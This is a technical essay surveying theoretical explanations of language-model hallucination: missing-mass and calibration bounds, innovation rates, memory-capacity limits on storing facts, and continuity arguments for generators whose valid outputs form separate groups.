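Suppose every text in a collection correctly states the birthday of one of 100 people, and each person appears equally often. A random sample of 160 training texts leaves out 20 of the people on average. If nothing in the sample hints at their birthdays, all 365 dates are equally likely for each of them. By Gibbs' inequality, a model then minimises its expected cross-entropy by giving each date a probability of 1/365. This prediction accurately reflects the data, but a date sampled from it is wrong 364 times out of 365.

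A model that only repeats its training texts avoids this error, and so does one that always answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that neither matches the distribution of text, which is what models are trained to do. Both give some true statements a probability of zero, so their expected cross-entropy is infinite.

The optimal estimator would also make no errors, because it would know all 100 birthdays. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues state that a perfect predictor trained on infinite error-free data would not generate falsehoods. This contradicts the claim by Liu, Hu and colleagues that optimal estimators hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues are right about models that predict a distribution, because the true distribution gives errors zero probability. In their account, the birthday errors are part of the estimation error, which the optimal estimator does not have.

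### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala turned this idea into a lower bound on the hallucination rate. In their framework, each document contains at most one factoid, and the training documents contain only true ones. The proof also assumes that facts are rare, with at most ρ true factoids for every false one, where ρ is small. Finally, it assumes that facts are "regular", which means that, given the training data, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency, so the data can't be used to tell unseen truths from falsehoods.

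The bound applies to models that are approximately calibrated. A model is calibrated if, when factoids are grouped by the probability the model gives them, the average true probability in each group equals that probability. This requirement is weak, because a model can meet it by giving every factoid the same probability, much as a forecaster can be calibrated by announcing the average annual chance of rain every day. The miscalibration, Mis, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the group averages.

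Calibration here concerns facts rather than tokens. Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are calibrated at the level of tokens, but they rarely state a false fact because they mostly write gibberish.

The remaining quantity is the missing mass, the total true probability of the statements that do not occur in the training data. Nobody can observe it directly, but Alan Turing devised an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents, n.

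To see why this works, take one document out of the sample. Its fact appears only once if it is absent from the other n − 1 documents, and the probability of that is the expected missing mass of a sample of n − 1 documents. Writing p_y for the true probability of fact y,

E[share of facts seen once] = Σ p_y(1 − p_y)^(n−1),  E[missing mass] = Σ p_y(1 − p_y)^n.

The two differ by at most 1/n. In the birthday example, about 32 of the 160 texts (20%) state a birthday that no other text mentions. The share of future texts that will be about the 20 missing people is also 20%.

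Let M be the Good–Turing estimate and η the probability that the bound fails. Kalai and Vempala prove that, for any training algorithm and with a probability of at least 1 − η,

hallucination rate ≥ M − Mis − 3ρ/η − √(6 ln(6/η)/n).

Suppose there are a million documents, 20% of them contain a fact that appears only once, and there are 100,000 false factoids for every true one. If the model is perfectly calibrated and η = 0.01, the last two terms are 0.003 and 0.0062. The model then hallucinates in at least 19.1% of its outputs.

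In the proof, every hallucination is an unseen statement because the training data contain no falsehoods. The hallucination rate is therefore the probability that the model gives to unseen statements minus the probability it gives to unseen truths. The second term is tiny because each unseen statement has at most about a ρ chance of being true. Calibration keeps the first term close to the missing mass. If a group contains both seen and unseen statements, averaging can move some probability from the unseen to the seen ones, but each seen statement gains at most the average probability of an unseen one, which is also tiny. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its mean, then turns these averages into a bound that holds with high probability.

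The main term cannot be much larger. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that draws a random memorised fact with probability 1 − M and a random unseen factoid otherwise. It is nearly calibrated with high probability, and its hallucination rate is at most M. A model that only repeats its training data never hallucinates, but its miscalibration is at least as large as the missing mass.

How much more data helps depends on how common the facts are. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a constant fraction of the entities appear exactly once, however large the collection grows. But their bound divides the number of such facts by the number of documents, and that ratio can still fall as documents are added. If the probability of the i-th most common fact is proportional to 1/i², about half of the distinct facts in any large sample appear exactly once, yet the missing mass falls from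 0.7% with 10,000 documents to 0.07% with a million. If the probabilities decrease more slowly, in proportion to 1/i^1.1, a hundred times as much data reduces the missing mass by only about a third.

### Generating valid text and recognising it

The bound is weak for birthdays. With 364 false dates for every true one, the term 3ρ/η is 0.82 at η = 0.01, so the bound is informative only if more than 82% of the training documents contain a birthday that appears once. Kalai and colleagues later found a more general argument that gives a much tighter bound in such cases.

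They compare a language model with a classifier that has to decide whether a given text is valid. In the test, half of the texts come from the true distribution p and are valid, while the other half are random members of the error set E. Any language model p̂ can serve as such a classifier: it accepts a text x if p̂(x) > 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of texts that it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), V the set of valid texts and T the set of accepted ones. Their first theorem states that

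err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,  with δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and δ is a calibration gap, the difference between how often the model and the true distribution produce texts that the classifier accepts. This δ is unrelated to the threshold in δ-hallucinations.

The proof considers the two kinds of misclassification separately. An error that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Valid texts that the classifier rejects have a true probability of twice their share of the test. The total probability the model gives to all rejected texts, valid or not, is within δ of their true probability. The valid texts among them contribute at most |V|/|E| to the model's total, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most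 1/|E|, so errors must contribute the rest. Adding up both cases gives the theorem.

The birthday example has 36,500 possible statements, of which 100 are valid and 36,400 are errors. Suppose the model has learned 80 birthdays and gives each a probability of 1/100. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 7,300 statements about the other people, so each has a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400. The classifier rejects all 7,300 and is wrong about 20. Those 20 make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%. The calibration gap is zero, because both the model and the true distribution give the accepted statements a total probability of 80%. The bound is therefore 0.2 − 100/36,400, or 19.7%. The actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

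If the model answers "I don't know" instead of guessing, and this counts as valid, it never makes an error. But it gives accepted texts a probability of 100%, compared with 80% under the true distribution, so the calibration gap is 0.2 and the bound drops below zero.

Training with cross-entropy tends to close this gap. If one multiplies the probabilities of all accepted texts by a factor s and rescales the total to one, the expected loss changes by

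−p(T) ln s + ln(s × p̂(T) + 1 − p̂(T)).

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is p̂(T) − p(T). Unless the gap is zero, a small change in s therefore lowers the loss. A model flexible enough to make such adjustments should end up with a small gap, at least if training lowers the expected loss and not just the loss on the training examples. Kalai and colleagues conclude that later training should teach models to abstain, which makes them less calibrated in this sense. They report that such training often fails because the usual tests reward guessing.

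OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with this view. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training, but less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that these measurements concern the choice between given options, not the facts that a model generates freely.

One might hope to solve the problem by adding abstentions to the training texts. Kalai and colleagues therefore extend the result to questions, some of which the training data answer with "I don't know". Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, so the other answers contain no clue to it. If sr is the number of questions that the N training examples answer exactly once, divided by N, then with a probability of at least 99%,

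err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For 100 million examples about birthdays, 20% of which are the only answer to their question, the bound for a calibrated model is 18.0%. There is also an efficient, calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most 20.1% with the same probability. Abstentions in the data do not remove the problem because they show when writers declined to answer, not which answers the model itself lacks.

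The theory fits some patterns in models' errors. Models rarely get country capitals or Einstein's birthday wrong, since training texts mention them many times, but are much more likely to get a birthday wrong if it appears only in an obituary. The theory does not fit the notorious problem of invented references to books and articles. Most publications appear on several websites and in other people's bibliographies, so these errors should be rare, yet a court fined lawyers $5,000 for citing cases that a language model had made up. Both papers conclude that such errors must have another cause, such as a network that stores titles less reliably than a database would.

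The theorem about classifiers also covers errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. Suppose a trigram model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of ..." and "He lost it and was completely out of ..." with "her mind" or "his mind". It predicts from only the previous two words, "out of", so it cannot tell the sentences apart. If both are equally common, this approximation error makes at least half of its answers wrong, however much data it has. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar problem when Kalai and colleagues asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

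### New statements and false statements

Das and Srivastava ask whether giving up calibration would be enough to avoid hallucinations. Their answer depends on the innovation rate, the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. If all training statements are true, a model can hallucinate only by innovating. Conversely, they prove that under their assumptions, a model that innovates also hallucinates with high probability.

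In the proof, K is the largest possible number of facts and |U| is the number of unseen statements. By the regularity assumption, every unseen statement has the same probability of being true. Since at most K of them can be true, that probability is at most K/|U|. So if a model gives any new statement a positive probability, that statement is false with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|.

The same reasoning limits how many of the new statements can be true. On average, true statements make up at most K/|U| of the innovation rate. By Markov's inequality, with a probability of at least 1 − η,

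hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(η|U|)).

If K/|U| = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, the factor in brackets is 1 − 0.0001/0.01 = 0.99. Therefore, with 99% probability, at least 99% of the model's new statements are false. A model that innovates 20% of the time would then hallucinate at least 19.8% of the time, whether or not it is calibrated.

A second theorem holds with even higher probability but gives a weaker bound. With a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1. Das and Srivastava describe a model's options as scattering or spiking. A model that scatters spreads its probability over many new statements, most of which are false because facts are rare. A model that spikes concentrates its probability on one new statement, which is almost certainly false too because the model has no way of picking a true one. If K/|U|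 = 0.0001, the theorem holds with at least 99.99% probability, but with 10,000 facts it guarantees only that at least one in 10,001 new statements is false.

Das and Srivastava's bounds do not assume that unseen statements have equal expected frequencies, and they do not weaken as the training collection grows. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds also avoids that assumption, but its error term grows with the size of the collection. With K/|U| = 0.0001, that bound gives no information once there are 10,000 documents, which could be misread as evidence that a large enough collection prevents hallucinations. More data can still reduce hallucinations in Das and Srivastava's framework, but only by reducing how often the model innovates.

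### Statements that follow from patterns

The conclusion that 99% of new statements are false cannot apply to ordinary text, because language models constantly write new sentences and most of them are not false. Kalai and Vempala give the example of 17 < 124398, which may appear nowhere in the training data, but a model that has learned to compare numbers can produce it without guessing. They argue that there is no statistical reason to hallucinate about such systematic facts, and their framework excludes these facts.

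Some facts follow patterns less strictly than arithmetic does but more than phone numbers do. If a person eats the same lunch every Tuesday, a model can guess next Tuesday's lunch quite reliably. Das and Srivastava allow for this in an appendix, where an unseen statement may be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. The factor in their bound then becomes 1 − rK/(η|U|). With the numbers above, it falls from 99% to 90% for r = 10 and to zero for r = 100.

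When r = 100, the most promising new statements may have a 1% chance of being true, compared with 0.01% for an average one. On average, at least 99% of the model's new statements would therefore still be false. The bound guarantees nothing here because the model's new statements might tend to be true or false together, in which case there could be a 1% chance that all of them are true. The minimum average share of false statements drops to one half only at r = 5,000, and at r = 10,000 a pattern can make a statement certain.

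So the effect of innovation depends on how well patterns predict the truth and how well the model has learned them. The theorem covers the case where there are no patterns to learn, which reasonably describes a question about a stranger's birthday. Physics problems do have patterns to learn, so a better model may well innovate more on them and hallucinate less.

Das and Srivastava tested their idea on n-gram models, which generalise trigrams to contexts of other lengths. They first used a data set that Miao and Kearns had created to study Kalai and Vempala's theory. It contains invented records of people, each with a name, a birth date, an employer and four other details. Every new record that the models produced was false. As Das and Srivastava say, this is to be expected, because the records contain so little structure.

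The second test used 2,350 customer reviews. Das and Srivastava trained n-gram models with contexts of different lengths and had a human and four language models judge whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts they rejected closely followed the share that were new. However, the judges assessed whether a text read like a review, not whether it was true. N-gram models are also poor at learning patterns, so when they don't copy a sentence they often garble it. A modern language model could write thousands of new reviews that the judges would accept, and its innovation rate would then be a poor guide to its hallucination rate.

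Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback could break the link between gaps in the training data and hallucination. If someone checks a model's outputs and retrains it on the results, the model gains information about statements that were not in its training data. Searching a database while answering also adds information. In their framework, both methods enlarge the set of seen statements, but the model can still hallucinate when it goes beyond that set.

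### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli reached the more sweeping conclusion that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its training data. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* gives a stronger version of their theorem: acceptable answers can be assigned to inputs in such a way that every computable language model gives unacceptable answers to infinitely many inputs.

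The proof uses a diagonal argument like Cantor's. It numbers all possible programs h₁, h₂, … and all possible inputs s₁, s₂, …. For each input sₙ, it defines the answers of the first n programs as unacceptable and all other strings as acceptable. Each program hₖ is therefore wrong on sₖ and every later input, although acceptable answers always exist because there are infinitely many strings. Any trained model that always gives the same answer to the same input is one of these programs, so better data or a better architecture cannot prevent these errors.

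The standard of truth in this proof is artificial, because true answers are defined as ones that disagree with the programs on a list. One of those programs always answers "I don't know", so from some point onwards that reply counts as wrong for every input. But a model that is allowed to abstain can avoid hallucinations altogether. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. In OpenAI's summary of the work, they say that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain, even though accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable.

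*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* offers a different reply, which concerns the probability of a hallucination rather than the number of inputs that cause one. The reply works even if abstaining counts as an error. It assumes that the training questions come from the same distribution as the users' questions, and that every training answer is acceptable. Then, for any standard of truth and any distribution of questions, enough training data makes the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

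The two theorems are compatible because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. For example, if each positive integer i is drawn with probability 1/2ⁱ, the probability of drawing a number above 20 is less than one in a million, even though there are infinitely many such numbers. Similarly, a model can fail on infinitely many questions but still rarely fail in use, if those questions make up a tiny share of what people ask.

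The proof uses a "rote memoriser", an algorithm that stores the training answers and returns an empty string for any question it has not seen. It can be wrong only about unseen questions, so its error rate is at most their total probability. That probability is the missing mass again, for questions instead of statements, and it shrinks towards zero as the training data grow.

The amount of data in this guarantee exceeds the number of possible inputs up to a certain length, which grows exponentially with that length. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. The paper also shows that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case without assumptions about language. Real questions repeat and follow patterns, so practical models can manage with far less data, but the theorem does not establish how much less.

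The diagonal argument does not explain the errors users see, because it would be equally true of a model that made one mistake in a trillion answers and of one that was always wrong. The positive theorem guarantees a low error rate, but only with more data than anyone could collect. Kalai and colleagues' bounds are more useful here because they connect the error rate with something developers can measure in their training data.

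### Validity and breadth

A model can also avoid errors by limiting what it outputs. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) introduced a framework for studying this trade-off without probabilities. A "language" is an infinite set of strings, which could be grammatical sentences or true statements. An adversary picks a target language from a known collection and reveals its strings one by one, so that every string eventually appears. After each example, the algorithm outputs a string that the adversary has not yet revealed. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point onwards, all its outputs belong to the target language.

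Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can do this for any countable collection of languages, that is, any whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Panigrahi and colleagues call this surprising, because earlier results had shown that an algorithm often cannot work out which language is the target.

A collection of sets of whole numbers shows how both can be true. Language L₁ contains all negative numbers and 1, L₂ contains all negative numbers, 1 and 2, and so on. L∞ contains all negative and all positive numbers. After the examples −5, 3 and 7, the target could be L₇, any later language or L∞. An algorithm that outputs only negative numbers is always right, but if the target is L∞, it misses all the positive ones. If it also outputs numbers above 7, it makes errors when the target is L₇. Waiting for more evidence doesn't solve this, because if the algorithm stops outputting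 numbers above 7, the adversary can reveal 8, wait until the algorithm stops outputting numbers above 8, and then reveal 9.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas examined this trade-off in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2025). According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, they found that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data either produces invalid outputs or fails to produce the full range of valid ones. The second failure is called mode collapse, and a model that always answers the number question with 3 and never with −3 has the same fault.

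An algorithm that gives up the full range can still produce a large part of the target language. Kleinberg and Wei measure breadth by density, the fraction of the target language's strings, counted in a fixed order, that an algorithm eventually produces. Panigrahi and colleagues report that one of their algorithms reaches a density of one half for every countable collection while making only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee a higher density, because it is not allowed to repeat the adversary's examples, which can make up half of the language.

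Panigrahi and colleagues find a strict hierarchy when errors may continue forever at a limited rate. For every rate above zero and up to 100%, there is a collection for which that is the lowest hallucination rate an algorithm can achieve. Some collections require infinitely many errors, though their rate can be zero. For others, the adversary can prevent any algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

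Accepting more errors does not always allow more breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection for which an algorithm can eventually stop making errors but cannot achieve a density above zero at any hallucination rate. For any density up to one half and any positive hallucination rate, they also construct a collection for which those two values are the best possible. This hierarchy of collections remains if the algorithm may not repeat its own outputs.

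Every collection of languages on which a model must hallucinate forever is uncountable, meaning that its languages can't be put in a numbered list. Computer programs can be, so any collection of languages that programs can recognise is countable. For such a collection, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem guarantees that some algorithm eventually stops making errors. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, and it allows the algorithm to keep every example it has seen, whereas a language model has to fit what it learns into a fixed number of parameters.

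## The view that limited memory is the cause

A language model can get a birthday wrong even if its training data stated the date correctly, because its parameters may not have room for every fact. Guo and Li isolate this cause by assuming perfect data, optimal training and a closed world, in which every claim outside the known facts counts as false. The training data contains every fact, so the missing mass is zero. They prove that the model still hallucinates if its memory is too small, and that under cross-entropy the best use of limited memory is to treat some false claims as true. This could explain errors that gaps in the data do not, such as invented references to widely cited articles.

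### The price of rejecting false claims

The confidence scores in Guo and Li's definition of hallucination amount to a membership test, in which the model has to identify which n of u plausible claims are on a randomly chosen list of facts. Its memory budget is the mutual information between its weights and the list, which is the number of bits of information the weights contain about which claims are facts.

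Let μ_K be the distribution of the scores that facts receive and μ_N the distribution for non-facts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, in bits, is

KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) log₂(μ_K(x)/μ_N(x)), summing over the scores x.

The KL divergence between the scores of facts and non-facts is zero if both receive the same scores equally often, and it grows as the typical scores of facts become rarer among non-facts. The main theorem states that, for long lists of facts that make up a vanishing share of the universe of facts and non-facts, the memory needed per fact is the smallest KL divergence between any two score distributions that meet the chosen limits on error.

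In the simplest case, the model accepts every fact and a share ε of the false claims. The sum has a single term, 1 × log₂(1/ε). An error rate of 1% requires 6.6 bits per fact, and 0.01% requires 13.3 bits. If there are a billion plausible false claims, the model accepts 10 million of them at 1% and 100,000 at 0.01%.

A counting argument gives the same memory requirement. Each possible state of the memory accepts a fixed set of about εu claims and works only for lists of facts entirely inside that set. A random list falls inside it with probability about εⁿ, so the model needs at least 1/εⁿ states to cover all lists, which takes n log₂(1/ε) bits. In principle, a model can reach this minimum by numbering a long series of random rules, each of which accepts any given claim with probability ε, and storing the number of the first rule that accepts all the facts. Finding this rule would take far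 too long in practice, but its number has only about n log₂(1/ε) bits.

The theorem implies that a model needs extra memory to say "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthday. A model that stores one of 365 dates for each person it knows needs log₂ 365 = 8.5 bits per person and can answer every question about those people's birthdays correctly. But it also produces a date for any stranger, because nothing in its memory marks the stranger as unknown. It therefore accepts one in 365 claims about strangers' birthdays, and 8.5 bits per known person is exactly what the theorem requires for that error rate. To abstain for 99% of strangers, the model needs another 6.6 bits for each person it knows.

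### Forgetting as an alternative

A model can also save memory by rejecting some facts. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, derive a bound for this case. If the scores carry R bits of information per fact and the model accepts a share α of the facts, the share β of false claims that it accepts is at least

β ≥ 2^(−(R + h(α))/α), with h(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α).

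The table applies this bound to a billion false claims.

| Memory per fact | False claims accepted if the model accepts all facts | 90% of facts | 50% of facts | 10% of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 250 million | 149 million | 16 million | 37 |
| 6.6 bits | 10 million | 4.2 million | 25,000 | fewer than 1 |
| 13.3 bits | 100,000 | 25,000 | 2.5 | fewer than 1 |

With only 2 bits per fact, a model could almost stop hallucinating by using all its memory on a tenth of the facts and rejecting everything else. So limited memory by itself forces a choice between hallucinating and forgetting, and the loss determines which is better.

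### Why cross-entropy favours confident errors

Under cross-entropy, the loss for a score of x is −ln x if the claim is a fact and −ln(1 − x) if it is not. The loss is therefore infinite if a model forgets a fact completely and gives it a score of zero, but only 1.61 if it gives a false claim a score of 0.8.

A model also wastes memory if it gives some false claims a middling score that no fact receives. Its memory already distinguishes those claims from facts, so it could lower their scores to zero and reduce its loss without using any more memory. Only false claims that the model cannot tell from facts should score above zero. Guo and Li prove that at the optimum all facts have one score, x*, and a share q of non-facts have the same score, while the rest score zero. The memory per fact is log₂(1/q), so the memory budget alone determines q.

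With 2 bits per fact, q is 25%. If facts and false claims count equally in the loss, the best score is x* = 1/(1 + q) = 0.8. The model is then 80% confident in every fact and in a quarter of all false claims, and its average loss is 0.31. Using the same memory to pick out only half of the facts would give an average loss of at least 0.51, and scoring every claim 0.5 would give 0.69. A threshold on the optimal model's scores can't reject these false claims without also rejecting the facts, because they have the same score.

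The model's confidence in these errors depends on the weights in the loss. If a fact counts λ times as much as a non-fact, the best score is λ/(λ + q). If the loss weighted facts and non-facts by how many there are, with 1,000 false claims for every fact, λ would be 0.001 and the score would fall to 0.4%. The model still could not distinguish the same quarter of false claims from facts, but it would not be confident in any of them. Limited memory therefore explains why the model confuses false claims with facts, but its high confidence comes from giving facts much more weight than their share of all plausible claims.

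### Random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested these predictions on small transformers. The universe contained all strings of 15 letters, about 1.7 × 10²¹ of them, and 15,145 random strings served as the facts. Each model had two layers and 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters, and trained for 30,000 rounds, each with all the facts and an equal number of fresh non-facts. Recording the list exactly would take about 58 bits per fact, but the models stored only about 2 bits per parameter, or roughly one to four bits per fact.

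Most non-facts scored near zero, but a visible share scored as high as the facts. The KL divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the minimum for the losses the models reached. When Guo and Li gave facts a low weight, the scores spread out instead of gathering at one value. The theory does not predict this spread. Raising the weight helped the models recognise facts, but it also made them accept more false strings and store less information per fact.

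They repeated the test with facts making up 0.3%, 3% and 30% of all claims. (They describe 0.3% as the share in the main experiment, but 15,145 out of 26¹⁵ strings is about one in 10¹⁷.) The divergence was 12–20% above the minimum at the two lower shares and 40–45% above at the highest. But at 30%, KL divergence no longer measures memory. One reported value is 3.86 bits per fact, more than the 2.94 needed to record the list exactly.

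In a second experiment, Guo and Li froze the original weights of the language model Qwen3.5-2B and trained a small set of added parameters to recognise 10,000 facts. These were either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had realistic opening digits and a valid check digit. In twelve runs, the divergence was 14–22% above the minimum, with no clear difference between the random numbers and the ISBNs. The model's earlier training sped up learning but did not improve the trade-off between memory and errors.

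In both experiments, the models learned from labelled falsehoods and judged finished claims. Ordinary language models learn mostly from unlabelled text and have to produce an answer themselves, so the results support the theory of the membership test more directly than its application to chatbots.

### How much a parameter can store

To measure storage capacity, researchers train models on random data, which a model can only memorise. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

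Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could recall every fact in a random list after training on each fact up to 40,000 times. For their six largest lists, the smallest transformers that succeeded stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. They emphasise that the width of the network had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But each entity needed its own row in a table of parameters, and for the longest list, with 49,920 facts, that table held 99% of all parameters. They also cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, who measured 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit after 100 times.

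At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits. That is enough to recognise 1.2 billion facts with an error rate of 0.01%, if it stored nothing else. But its training text may take up about 7 terabytes. Even by Morris and colleagues' higher estimate, the model could hold only 3.6 gigabytes, roughly 1/2,000 of that.

Different kinds of knowledge must therefore share limited memory. A bit of memory used to store a fact reduces the loss by about one bit each time the fact comes up, so its value depends on how common the fact is. Grammar and other general patterns come up constantly, so they are worth learning first. Guo and Li add that common training methods discourage pure memorisation, which further reduces the memory available for arbitrary facts. In their experiment with Qwen3.5-2B, the added parameters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits each.

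Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, show that a model can devote very little of its memory to one family of facts. They mixed invented biographies with web text and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the data or less, and its accuracy rose steadily only above 30%. Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the data, the model still recalled almost none of them after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

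Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the most valuable items first. Because all the biographies were equally common, they became worth storing at about the same point, which explains the sudden jump. When the training data included fewer biographies, each one appeared more often and the model remembered more in total. *Cram Less to Fit More* similarly finds that when the training data contain more facts than a model can store, its accuracy on facts falls below what its capacity allows, especially if some facts are much more common than others.

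### Larger models, extra training and retrieval

A larger model can use more memory for each fact, and each additional bit halves the share of false claims it accepts. Doubling the memory per fact from 6.6 to 13.3 bits reduces that share from 1% to 0.01%. This gain disappears if developers also double the number of facts the model has to store. It also depends on whether the network can use the extra memory, which may be harder if its outputs can change only smoothly. An optimal estimator, which has no memory limit, would not make these errors.

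*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) supports the link between model size and factual knowledge. Li tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,311 questions about facts of varying obscurity. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer models were not detectably more accurate than older ones of the same size. Better training methods have improved reasoning at a given size, but apparently have not increased the number of obscure facts a model can store.

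Guo and Li expect extra training on a family of facts to increase the memory a model uses for it, but this training can harm other knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a model trained on a mixture of known and new facts. Its accuracy on other facts it had already learned peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new ones. Accuracy remained stable when the training contained only known facts, so the new facts caused the decline. The experiment does not show that the memory was full, because new facts can interfere with old ones even when a model has spare capacity. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a few known facts late in training reduces the problem.

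Retrieval avoids the memory limit by finding relevant documents and adding them to the prompt, so the model's weights don't have to contain every fact. *T1* (2025) proves a similar result for a model that checks whether a + b = c. The information that a near-optimal learner must store about the table of sums grows at least as fast as the cube of the problem size, but the learner need not store any if it has a tool that checks sums. A search system can still miss the right document, and the model can still misread it.

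### Beyond the closed world

In practice, a model that rejected every unseen claim would also reject correct conclusions from known facts. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother, even if no text states it. Xu, Guo and colleagues extend the theory to such cases by dividing knowledge into rules and arbitrary facts.

One rule can replace many separate facts, but storing it takes memory. Suppose a model has to accept all of 1,000 arbitrary facts and has 10,000 bits to store them. With 10 bits per fact, it accepts at least about 0.1% of false claims. If rules take up 4,000 of those bits, 6 bits per fact remain and the minimum rises to about 1.6%.

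Xu, Guo and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial family-like relations governed by 16, 256 or 6,400 rules. With the number of training examples fixed, models of the same size accepted more false claims when there were more rules, and larger models accepted fewer. This agrees with the theory, although the experiment did not measure how much memory the rules and facts used.

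## The view that models change too smoothly between valid answers

A model with plenty of data and memory can still give implausible answers if its output can only change gradually. Image generators and many robot controllers turn random noise into an output, and similar noise usually gives similar outputs. If the valid answers form separate groups, such a model that covers two of them will sometimes produce invalid outputs that fall between them. This could explain blends such as 0.6 in models not designed to output an average.

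### Why the output has to cross the gap

Soh and Lim prove this for a robot policy that is given the exact state of its surroundings, which rules out errors of perception. The policy turns a noise value z into an action. The proof needs three conditions. First, an unbroken path must connect any two noise values, as it does for Gaussian noise. Second, the action must depend continuously on the noise. Third, the valid actions must form at least two separate groups, such as the routes to the left and right of a kitchen island, and every invalid action must stay invalid under a small enough change.

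Suppose one noise value gives a route on the left and another gives a route on the right. As the noise moves gradually from the first value to the second, the route also changes gradually. Because the two groups of valid routes are separate, at least one noise value along the way must give an invalid route. Because of the margin and the continuity, all noise values close enough to that one also give invalid routes. Gaussian noise has a positive probability of falling in that small region, so the hallucination rate is above zero.

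The same argument applies to the number question. A continuous function that gives −3 for some noise and 3 for other noise must take every value in between. For example, let z be a standard normal variable and let the output be 30z, cut off at −3 and 3. When z is 0.02, the output is 0.6. The output is wrong whenever z lies between −0.1 and 0.1, which happens about 8% of the time.

### How smoothness limits the hallucination rate

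To find a minimum rate, Soh and Lim use the Lipschitz constant L, here the largest factor by which the policy can stretch the distance between two noise values. Suppose that the modes are at least 2W apart and that pᵢ is the probability of an action in mode i. Then the hallucination rate H satisfies

H ≥ Σ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) + W/L) − pᵢ] − q(R), summing over the modes,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The last term allows for policies that are smooth only for typical noise. The constant L has to hold only within a distance R of the origin, pᵢ counts only noise inside that ball, and q(R) is the probability of noise outside it. If L holds everywhere, the last term disappears.

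The proof starts from the regions of noise that the policy maps to each mode. Actions in different modes are at least 2W apart, and the policy stretches distances by at most L, so these regions are at least 2W/L apart. Each region can therefore be surrounded by a shell of thickness W/L, and these shells don't overlap. Noise in a shell leads to an action close to a mode but outside it, which is invalid. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the smallest probability a shell can have, because it shows that among all regions with probability p, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when it expands by a given distance.

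With two equally likely modes, each has probability p = (1 − H)/2. If L holds everywhere, the bound then requires Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + W/L) to be at most one half. So p can be at most Φ(−W/L), which means

H ≥ 2Φ(W/L) − 1.

In the number example, W = 3 and L = 30, so W/L = 0.1 and the minimum is 8.0%. The function 30z with cut-offs attains it exactly, so no stronger bound is possible for two equal modes. The same calculation gives a lower bound for ten equally likely modes:

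| W/L | Minimum rate, two modes | Lower bound, ten modes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 0.80% | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.08% | 0.18% |

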